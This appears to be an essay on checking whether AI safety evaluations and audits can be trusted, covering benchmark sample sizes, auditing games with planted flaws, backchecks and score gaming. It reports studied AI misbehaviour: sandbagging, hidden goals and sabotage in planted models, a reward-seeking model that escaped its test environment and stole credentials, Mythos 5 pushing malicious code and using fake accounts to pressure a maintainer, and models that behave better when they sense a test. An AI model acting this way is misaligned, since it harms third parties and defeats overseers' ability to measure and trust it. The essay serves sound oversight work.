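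Attack success rates also depend heavily on how many tries testers allow per request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests with effectively 392 tries at each, and another succeeded on 31% with one try at each. An attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random. At least one try succeeded on 83% of the requests. Other researchers had reported 31% for a single try, though with a different scorer. So a developer that allows one try per request can report a much lower rate than a persistent attacker would achieve.

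Some "successes" aren't harmful. Those 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but one asked about the paid subscription model of adult websites. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in the political category clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A perfectly safe model would answer many such questions.

Scoring errors can also make equally vulnerable models look different. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two models, and the scorer judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. But the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the scorer's errors are mostly false alarms on one model and mostly missed harm on the other.

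### Kaur's survey of eight test suites

Kaur applied the formulas to eight widely used test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 items. If an unsafe model responds harmfully to 1 in 100 prompts, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. If it responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000, none of the suites is large enough. At that rate, an unsafe model would get a clean result on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time.

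Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts than showing that a single model's harm rate is below a given limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model. Testers using AdvBench would detect that fall about 23% of the time, and those using the largest suite would detect it 59% of the time. A developer could therefore have good evidence that a model's harm rate is below 1%, but not that the model is safer than its predecessor.

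Kaur concludes that clean results on current benchmarks are strong evidence about common harms and weak evidence about rare ones. Both parts seem right, and the first usefully corrects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless. But the survey doesn't show which real harms are common enough for a clean result to be strong evidence about them. Kaur assumed the harm rates, partly from published estimates, and treated the suites as differing only in size. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, for instance, uses harmless prompts to test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The calculations also treat prompts as independent, so they probably overstate how much a clean result on AdvBench proves, because many of its prompts are near-duplicates.

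Developers could easily publish what readers need for these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine of their disclosures from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the disclosures included enough information to correct for similar prompts.

### Looking for rarer harms

Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most that a benchmark could feasibly include. With that many, a clean result can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe if an unsafe model would give harmful answers to fewer than about 1.4 in 100,000 prompts and a safe model would do so half as often. That limit on prompts is an assumption, and testers can also learn more from each prompt than whether a single answer was harmful.

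Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With one answer per request, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to 0.3% of them. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure rose from 1.6% to 74%. Scoring mistakes may explain some of the increase, since a scorer that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once. Still, a test that takes one answer per request can produce a nearly clean result even when many requests carry a small risk of a harmful answer.

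Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common and sampled from the altered version instead. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one. This let them estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers per request. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. It also measures the risk for one wording at a time, and an innocuous rewording can change that risk by several orders of magnitude.

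In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test requests to predict how risky the worst request in a larger set would be. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce the harmful behavior, then extrapolate from the ten highest estimates. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide for a release decision, and the method assumes that the test requests come from the same mix as the real ones.

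OpenAI has published a good example of how to report a clean result. Before looking at the data, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 1 in 35,000 responses or more. They then audited about 700,000 conversations from after the release of GPT-5.4 and found none. The rule of three would have given a much lower bound, about 1 in 233,000. They chose a more cautious one because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice only behaviors that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new behaviors. Their only evidence that the audit would notice even those is that it would have caught one fairly common behavior, calculator hacking, in an earlier model. The conversations took place after the release, so the result couldn't inform the decision to release.

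Even large samples can miss very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its simulations at failures that occur in about 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends red-teaming and targeted tests for anything rarer. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a test of one million simulated conversations will miss it about 90% of the time. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends that developers say plainly that a clean result can't establish safety, and name the other evidence they rely on.

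## Test the evaluation on models with known problems

Kaur's formulas depend on how often an evaluation catches an unsafe model, a rate Kaur mostly had to assume. The most direct way to measure it is to run the evaluation on models known to have a problem. In an exercise called an auditing game, researchers train a fault into some models, mix them with models that lack it, and give the unlabeled set to auditors. The researchers then count how many of the faulty models the auditors identify.

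### How to run the test

The people who plant the problem should be separate from the people who look for it, and they should want the auditors to fail. A developer that tests its own audit might be tempted to plant something obvious so that the audit passes. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest over sandbagging that the UK's AI Security Institute set up between two separate teams. A planting team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tasks, aiming to fool an auditing team of about the same size.

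Someone outside both teams should enforce the rules and keep the answer key. In the Institute's game, a referee did this, and auditors had to disclose anything they learned about how the planting team had trained the models. The teams played a practice round first, partly to check for leaks.

The team that plants a problem in a model has to prove that the problem is there, because otherwise an evaluation that finds nothing might be correct. Taylor and colleagues counted a model as a sandbagger only if it could score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task than it normally did.

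Clean models are necessary because an auditor who flags every model will catch every planted problem. They should be as odd as the faulty ones, or auditors can pick out the faulty ones just by noticing which models have had extra training. In the Institute's game, one clean model sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. It's also better not to tell auditors how many models are faulty. If they know that two out of five are, they can clear the other three without examining them once they've found two.

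Both misses and false alarms affect how strongly an auditor's approval suggests that a model is clean. Suppose two auditors each examine 20 faulty and 20 clean models. Auditor A approves 4 of the faulty models and 18 of the clean ones, so the likelihood ratio of an approval is 0.20 / 0.90, or 0.22. Auditor B approves only 1 faulty model and 2 clean ones, for a ratio of 0.05 / 0.10, or 0.5. A reader who put the chance of a fault at 10% before the audit should lower it to about 2.4% after an approval from A, but only to 5.3% after one from B. B's approval is weaker evidence, even though B misses fewer faulty models, because B also rejects most of the clean ones.

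Auditing games with only a few models leave a lot of uncertainty about the auditor's catch rate. An auditor who catches 3 faulty models out of 3 might still have a long-run catch rate as low as 37%, because an auditor with that rate would catch all 3 about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the auditor would have to catch 59 out of 59.

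### What auditors have caught so far

In an early auditing game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams with different levels of access examined one model that had a hidden goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which mentions this game, is a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behavior, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigates each model and tries to work out what is wrong with it.

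In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tested a lighter version of the company's pre-release audit on five versions of Claude, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work.

| Experiment | Who looked | Faulty models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal, 2025 | Four human teams, all examining one model | Three of the four teams caught it | No clean models |
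| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | Human team, 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase two, with permission to train the models | Same team, 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | AI agent | 35.5% of runs | No clean models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best added tool | AI agent | 58.0% of runs | No clean models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person using an AI agent, two hours | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

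After phase one of the sandbagging game, the auditors were confident that only one of the five models was fit to deploy, and it was a sandbagger. They had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, but the sandbaggers' mistakes looked just like those of a weaker model, and the clean models' harmless quirks looked suspicious. Probes, simple programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, did better, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them, partly because the quirks set off false alarms there too.

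In phase two, the auditors could briefly train a model on a correct answer to a test question and see whether its score jumped. One example was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers. The auditors ran out of time to try this on every model, but later analysis suggested that it would have exposed the sandbagger they missed and cleared one of the clean models. Training sometimes improved clean models too, so it removes sandbagging more reliably than it detects it. Removing it may be enough for someone who only wants to know how dangerous a model is. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* cautions that this training may not be feasible for open-ended tasks, where it is hard to show the model a perfect answer, and that outside testers don't always have the access it requires.

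AuditBench's scoring is generous, since the agent can submit ten guesses and needs only one to be right. Even so, the agent usually failed when it could only talk to the model. The best tool used another AI model to write many varied prompts for the target. Success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behavior and how they had trained the model not to admit it. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model but only 22.2% on the hardest. No tool raised its success on the hardest type by more than 2.1 points over plain conversation. Because the collection has no clean models, a reader can't calculate a false-alarm rate or a likelihood ratio from these figures.

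Anthropic's perfect score is encouraging but covers an easy case. The sabotaging models weren't trained to hide what they were doing, and Treutlein and colleagues claim only that the audit would catch a model that sabotages openly. Tossing a coin for each model would also get all five right about 3% of the time. The auditor plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, so the result may not carry over to less experienced auditors.

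The automated part of the same audit did much worse. The AI agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, along with average scores and a summary report for each model. Only the most blatant saboteur stood out in these scores and reports. The agent had nearly always labeled individual acts of sabotage correctly, but they were hard to pick out because all five models behaved somewhat erratically across the transcripts. The human auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A system card that gives only averages from an automated audit could therefore look much the same whether or not the model is a saboteur.

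Running an automated audit many times makes it more likely to find the problem. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, an AI agent solved the hidden-goal game in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic had also used that game to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

### When the auditors don't know it is a test

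All the human auditors in these games knew they were taking part in a game, and people tend to be more careful when they know someone is checking. Crime laboratories have the same problem. Accredited labs must take regular proficiency tests, but *Blind testing in firearms* notes that examiners know which cases are tests, and that the packaging and paperwork differ from those of real cases. Accuracy on these tests may therefore be higher than in everyday work.

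In *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (1988), researchers sent samples to 50 commercial laboratories, some openly as tests and some disguised as ordinary work. Some samples contained drugs at levels typical of casual use and others contained none. The laboratories appeared to miss more drugs in the disguised samples. But the researchers had considerable trouble carrying out the disguised tests, so some of the apparent misses may not have been the laboratories' fault.

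The Houston Forensic Science Center now routinely runs blind tests in addition to the tests it is required to run. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the center first studied how each section receives evidence, so that mock cases would look real. Its firearms examiners worked on 51 mock cases between December 2015 and June 2021 and reached 570 conclusions, none of them unsatisfactory. But they answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. Whether this is a good record depends on whether an inconclusive answer counts as a miss.

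AI auditors can be noncommittal too. An auditor who answers "needs further investigation" for every model will never be wrong, so a game's scoring rule should specify in advance how to score that answer. Taylor and colleagues required the auditors to state the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win outright, the auditors had to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every clean model at most 50%, and the referee had to find their evidence reasonably clear.

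A regulator could borrow Houston's method by arranging for a developer to send its usual outside testers a planted model in place of a new pre-release version. The testers would need to agree beforehand to occasional unannounced tests. Each test would also take time they could have spent on a real model.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

Nobody has a complete list of a model's natural flaws, but a reviewer can estimate how many the auditors missed by having two teams examine the same model independently and comparing what they find. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

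Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 20. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 15 are half the total, so there are about 30. Together the teams found 25 different flaws (20 + 15 − 10), which leaves about 5 that neither found. The estimate is rough because the lists are short, and a standard 95% range extends to about 11 unseen flaws.

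The calculation assumes that a flaw on the first team's list is no easier for the second team to find than any other flaw. If both teams look in the same places, the estimate will be too low. For example, the model might have 60 flaws, 30 of which appear only in languages other than English. If both teams test only in English, they could still produce lists of 20 and 15 flaws with 10 in common. The estimate would again be 5 unseen flaws, but the true number would be 35, and the teams could not detect the mistake from their lists.

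A milder version of the problem is probably common, because flaws that are obvious to one team tend to be obvious to the other. Imagine a model with 20 obvious flaws and 30 obscure ones, and two teams that each find 80% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the obscure ones. Each team will find about 19 flaws, with about 13 in common, so together they will find about 25. The formula then gives a total of about 28, which implies that about 3 flaws remain unseen instead of the actual 25 or so.

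It helps to choose teams that work differently, because they would find more flaws between them. In AuditBench, the agent did slightly worse overall when it could read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, but it found different things. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri, it identified models that defer to users who are wrong, compared with 17 without. It identified models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without. Teams with such different strengths would also have fewer flaws in common, which could make the estimate too high, but for a safety decision an overestimate is better than an underestimate. The teams shouldn't see each other's lists until both are final, and they need a rule for deciding when two findings are the same flaw, since loose matching increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

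Planted flaws can replace one of the teams. Another of Anthropic's agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, with a person reviewing the transcripts it produced. If it found 14 natural flaws in a new model at the same 70% success rate, the model would have about 20 in all.

### Are planted problems like natural ones?

The last calculation works only if natural flaws are about as easy to find as planted ones. Many researchers doubt this, including some who run these games, and there is evidence that planting a problem can make it too easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow topics. The training had left traces in the models' internal activity, even when they processed unrelated text. An AI agent that could see these traces was more than twice as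 good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models. Adding unrelated material to the training data removed most of the traces, though it sometimes also weakened the planted behavior.

The agent could see the traces only by comparing the model with a copy from before the narrow training. An auditor of a new commercial model may have no copy that is known to lack the problem, so a catch rate that depends on this comparison is weak evidence of what a real audit would catch. This is less of a problem for games in which the auditors mostly read transcripts and talked to the models.

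Planting a problem carelessly can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied 80 small models with hidden decision rules. They found that the training that planted these rules had damaged the models' general abilities, lowering their scores for ordinary conversation to about 86% of the original model's. They planted the same rules again with a gentler training method, which largely repaired the damage, and then tried nine auditing tools on both sets. One tool, the logit lens, reads likely output words from partway through a model's computation. With it, the auditing agent's success rose most for the models whose general abilities had recovered most. The logit lens also worked better on the less damaged models among 19 from another collection, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). These are correlations in small models, but they suggest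 that a model with a planted problem should pass an ordinary ability test before anyone uses it to judge auditors.

The AI Security Institute thinks sandbagging planted in a model may be harder to detect than sandbagging that arises on its own. The team that planted it trained the models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to plan how to do it. A model that sandbagged without such training would probably have to work out when and how to underperform, and auditors might be able to see this in its reasoning. Taylor and colleagues add that such a model could instead be harder to detect if it adapted to the auditors' methods.

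The best evidence about natural problems comes from a model whose misbehavior nobody chose. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's real training tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated hacking tests, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get the answer key. But it appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear score to maximize, and the researchers found it very hard to detect any problem with normal behavioral evaluations. This near-natural problem was therefore harder to find by ordinary means than the open saboteurs in Anthropic's earlier game.

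However, an evaluation aimed at the right situation did expose the problem. Some of the hacking simulations copied real incidents, and a copy of the model from before the cheating began never made an unauthorized attack in them. A developer could keep copies from before and after the cheating began and run each new alignment evaluation on both. If the evaluation gives both the same result, it can't detect this kind of problem, so a pass by the next model is no evidence that the problem is absent.

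*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to calibration checks on an instrument. An instrument that passes may still be inaccurate in the field, but there is no basis for calling it accurate if it fails. The same is true of tests on planted models. Auditors who can't find planted sandbagging have little basis for saying that a new model isn't sandbagging, and even finding it every time shows only that they can catch that kind. Nobody knows which planted models are closest to the next real problem, so a reviewer should ask for results on several kinds and give the most weight to the worst result. For the AuditBench agent, that means giving more weight to the 22.2% average on the hardest type of model than to the 58.0% with the best tool.

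## Repeat the measurements and look for traces of gaming

Auditors who find every planted problem can still misreport a real model's results through haste, selective reporting or dishonesty. A second team can check for this by repeating a random sample of the first team's measurements without notice and comparing the results. Researchers used such backchecks on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. But if a model behaves well only during tests, the repeated measurements will look as good as the originals, so a reviewer also needs to compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use.

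### How to run a backcheck

The first team hands over every result, including any it left out of its report. Someone independent draws the sample only after that, because a team that knew which results would be repeated could take care with only those. The second team repeats each chosen measurement without seeing the original score. If the model is already on sale, the second team should use an ordinary customer account so that the developer can't recognize the repeats and treat them differently.

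The two teams' settings have to match. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarizes guidance from a network of government institutes on both how the model produces its answers and how testers score them. For a backcheck, matching both means using the same model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring instructions.

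If the auditors misreported 10% of their results, each random repeat has a 90% chance of checking a correctly reported one. The chance that 22 repeats all miss the misreported results is 0.9²², or about 10%, so 22 repeats will catch at least one about 90% of the time.

| Share of results misreported | Repeats for a 90% chance of catching one | Repeats for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 |
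| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

These figures are for a long list of results. With a list of 100, of which 10 are false, 20 repeats are enough for a 90% chance of catching at least one. The table also assumes that repeating a false result always exposes it. If random variation hides half of the false results, the second team needs 45 repeats instead of 22.

Even if all 22 repeats agree with the originals, the 95% upper bound on the share of false results is about 13%. A random sample is also likely to miss a single false result, which could be the one that decided the release. If the auditors falsified one of 100 results, repeating 22 at random would find it only 22% of the time. So the second team should also repeat the most important results, but count them separately because they aren't part of the random sample.

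### Honest variation and misreporting

Two honest runs of the same test often disagree. Say the auditors reported 4 harmful outputs in 200, which barely passed, and the second team finds 8. That difference is weak evidence of gaming, because two honest runs with 12 harmful outputs between them would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time.

The direction of the differences is more informative than any single gap. Honest errors should make the repeat look worse than the original about as often as they make it look better. Chance could easily make the repeat worse in 13 of 22 cases, but chance alone would make it worse in 18 or more only about 0.2% of the time.

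Even then, the cause might be a stricter scorer or an update to the model. The second team can narrow it down by first rescoring the original transcripts. If the new scores are harsher, the difference lies in the scoring. If the scores agree, the team can rerun the original prompts with the auditors' own software. A gap in the rerun suggests that the model has changed or that the auditors reported an unusually good run. If the gap appears only when the second team uses its own tools and prompts, the likely cause is elicitation. The team should also repeat some of its own runs to learn how much the results vary when nobody has a reason to skew them.

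Published AI results rarely allow this kind of diagnosis. METR's RE-Bench score for Claude Sonnet 3.6 was more than twice Anthropic's, but without the transcripts an outsider can't tell how much of the difference came from elicitation and how much from scoring. Judging by the Evaluation Cards data, disagreement between measurements is also too common to be suspicious in itself. Most results have no second measurement to compare them with.

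Transluce, an outside research organization, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the scope and quality of the company's internal alignment evaluations. Rerunning a random sample of those evaluations would be a natural addition.

### Scores that crowd a threshold

Gaming can leave traces in the published numbers that a reader can look for without access to the model. If developers push failing scores just past a threshold, too many scores will fall just on the passing side and too few just on the failing side. Suppose 17 scores lie close to a threshold and 14 of them pass. If each score were equally likely to fall on either side, 14 or more would pass only about 0.6% of the time.

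*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) applied a more elaborate version of this test to Chinese air-quality data. Local officials' performance reviews depended partly on the number of "blue-sky days", when the city's pollution index was below 100. Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily readings from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010 and checked whether the number of days dropped abruptly at the cut-off. They found such a drop in about half the cities for coarse particles, known as PM10.

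In the 2013 draft of the paper, Ghanem and Zhang flagged 61 cities and found no evidence of manipulation in the other 50. Their test would flag about 5% of honest cities by chance, which would be five or six if all 111 were honest. They found no similar pattern for sulfur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely determined whether a day counted as blue-sky, so officials had little reason to alter those readings.

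An honest city could also have many days just below the cut-off, perhaps because it closed factories to meet its target. But no city can control its air precisely enough to produce a sharp break at one exact reading, so Ghanem and Zhang looked for such a break. They used the raw readings because the formula for the official index can create breaks in honest data. The test would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because that would leave no break.

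Later evidence supports their suspicion. After China automated its monitoring stations, reported pollution rose. Satellites showed no change in the actual air, according to Greenstone, He and colleagues, who also found that more polluted cities had underreported more. Some gaming continued despite automation. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that police in Xi'an arrested five environmental officials for tampering that included stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors.

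A crowding test is much weaker for AI, where a developer may publish only a few scores with numerical thresholds. If four scores are close to the line, all four would pass by chance 6% of the time. Pooling scores from many tests gives a larger sample, but five points from the limit may mean something different on a biology quiz than on a hacking test. Scores from the same model also aren't independent. And passing and failing scores may not be equally likely, because companies tend not to release models that fail. If a score near the line had a 60% chance of passing without gaming, 14 or more of the 17 would pass about 4.6% of the time, compared with 0.6% at even odds.

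A sharp break is also weaker evidence of false figures in AI evaluations than in air pollution data. A developer can improve its safeguards until the model passes and then stop, which produces a cluster of honest results just inside the limit. The cluster is still a reason to doubt that the model would pass with new prompts, so a reviewer who sees one should ask for a rerun.

Missing results can also be a trace of gaming. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 US air monitors tended to stop recording on days when local governments had warned of high pollution. They found clusters of monitors with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City recorded 33% less often on those days. An AI auditor with complete logs can similarly check whether crashes, timeouts and exclusions are more common on the tests where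 the developer had most reason to expect a bad result.

### Good behavior only while someone is measuring

Local governments can also game a measurement by changing what happens while it takes place. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particle pollution only one day in six and publishes the schedule in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites. On average, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap was over 7% in counties whose readings had exceeded the annual limit in the previous month, and not detectable in counties whose readings had been far below it that month.

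Weather and traffic are unlikely explanations, since neither follows a six-day cycle. Zou also found no gap at sites that measured pollution every day, or around monitors that followed the six-day schedule but had no legal limit to meet. When a site closed, the gap there disappeared. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap, since they were about 10% more likely on monitored days to issue pollution warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy.

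The air really was cleaner on monitored days, so nobody had to falsify a reading, and a second instrument next to the first would have confirmed the result. More frequent measurement may help. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant, though Zou found signs that some gaming was still possible there.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a more extreme case. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on California roads with portable measuring equipment. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The third generally met the limit except on hilly routes. But the two worst cars passed the official test in the laboratory.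 Repeated laboratory runs gave similar figures, so a backcheck in the laboratory would have supported the wrong conclusion. The university received only about $69,387 for the project, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

Volkswagen's software turned the full emissions controls on only during official tests, as EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains. About 590,000 cars in the United States had the software, and some emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure.

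The road tests revealed a gap but not its cause, so investigators still had to find the software. Diesel vehicles in general emit more on the road than in certification tests, and ICCT lists several possible reasons besides cheating, including faulty equipment, poor maintenance and badly designed tests.

### Models that recognize a test

AI models can recognize that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently, even if their developers didn't instruct them to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The blogger cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) gives Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 as 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

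The two figures measure different things. AISI's figure counts cases in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. For Anthropic's figure, an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. Anthropic counts only scores of 6 or more, which mean the awareness seemed to shape something the model did. An automated auditor may also rewind a conversation when the model mentions a test and try another approach, so the rate depends on whether testers count the abandoned branches.

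Neither figure measures how much better or worse the model behaved as a result, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying so little about this. A high rate of suspicion isn't necessarily a problem, because a model that suspected a test just as often in real work couldn't limit its good behavior to tests. A reviewer therefore needs to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use and how its behavior changes when it does.

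A simple way to measure the change is to run the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, two days after the release of Claude Fable 5.2, using a task on which the model tended to cheat. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%.

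If these rates are right, 20 runs would show no cheating about 23% of the time with the added line and about 0.02% of the time without the line. About 35 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect this large, while detecting a drop as small as Fable 5.1's would take about 2,400 of each. But peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from one artificial task.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result with other tests, which examined how AI agents react to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, the opposite of what happened with Volkswagen. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. But telling it what the evaluation was testing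 changed its success rate substantially, raising it if the description was correct and lowering it if the description was false.

The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's line tells the model both that it is being tested and that the test measures behavior, which is close to stating the objective. If so, testers who ask only whether a model recognized the test miss the more important question of what it inferred the test was for.

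Believing that nothing is real can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, but caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The seven models in the exercise made 122 attempts in total, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

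When AISI's researchers recreated the situation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. This seems right, since the model was wrong about these targets. A developer would bias its evaluation toward a pass if it dismissed bad results because the model had recognized a test, but accepted good results from models that had done the same.

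Good behavior is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Testers could investigate this by making the scenario more realistic in steps. If the model behaves worse as it becomes less suspicious that it is being tested, better training is at most part of the explanation.

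But a model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have recognized a test, and Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its August risk assessment, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. A sandbagging model could avoid mentioning the test for the same reason that it underperforms. Comparing behavior in tests and in real use avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't depend on detecting what the model suspects.

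As with diesel cars, a gap between the two can have innocent causes, such as harder tasks in the test. As a control, similar to Zou's comparison with sites that had no limit to meet, testers can measure the same gap on tasks where the model has no reason to look safer than it is, such as formatting a spreadsheet. If the gap is just as large there, the test setting is probably responsible.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and internal use as well as running fixed tests. Hsu and Arnesen say they are starting to track the gap between evaluations and production directly. An outsider checking their figures would need records of real use as well as the test results.

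## Check who chose and paid the auditor

The company under audit usually picks and pays the auditor. An auditor who wants more work therefore has a reason to be lenient, and a company that dislikes one auditor's standards can look for another.

Suppose an auditor would wrongly approve an unsafe model 30% of the time and rightly approve a safe one 90% of the time. Approval is then three times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, so it is useful evidence of safety. Now suppose the developer can find out how three such auditors, judging independently, would rule, and hire one that would approve. An unsafe model will then get an approval about 66% of the time and a safe one nearly always, so approval is only about 1.5 times as likely for a safe model. The published report could look the same in both cases.

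### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when companies can no longer choose their auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the regulator.

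The system already had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

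The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half went on hiring their own auditors. For the rest, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues changed four things over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced backchecks of a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
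- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

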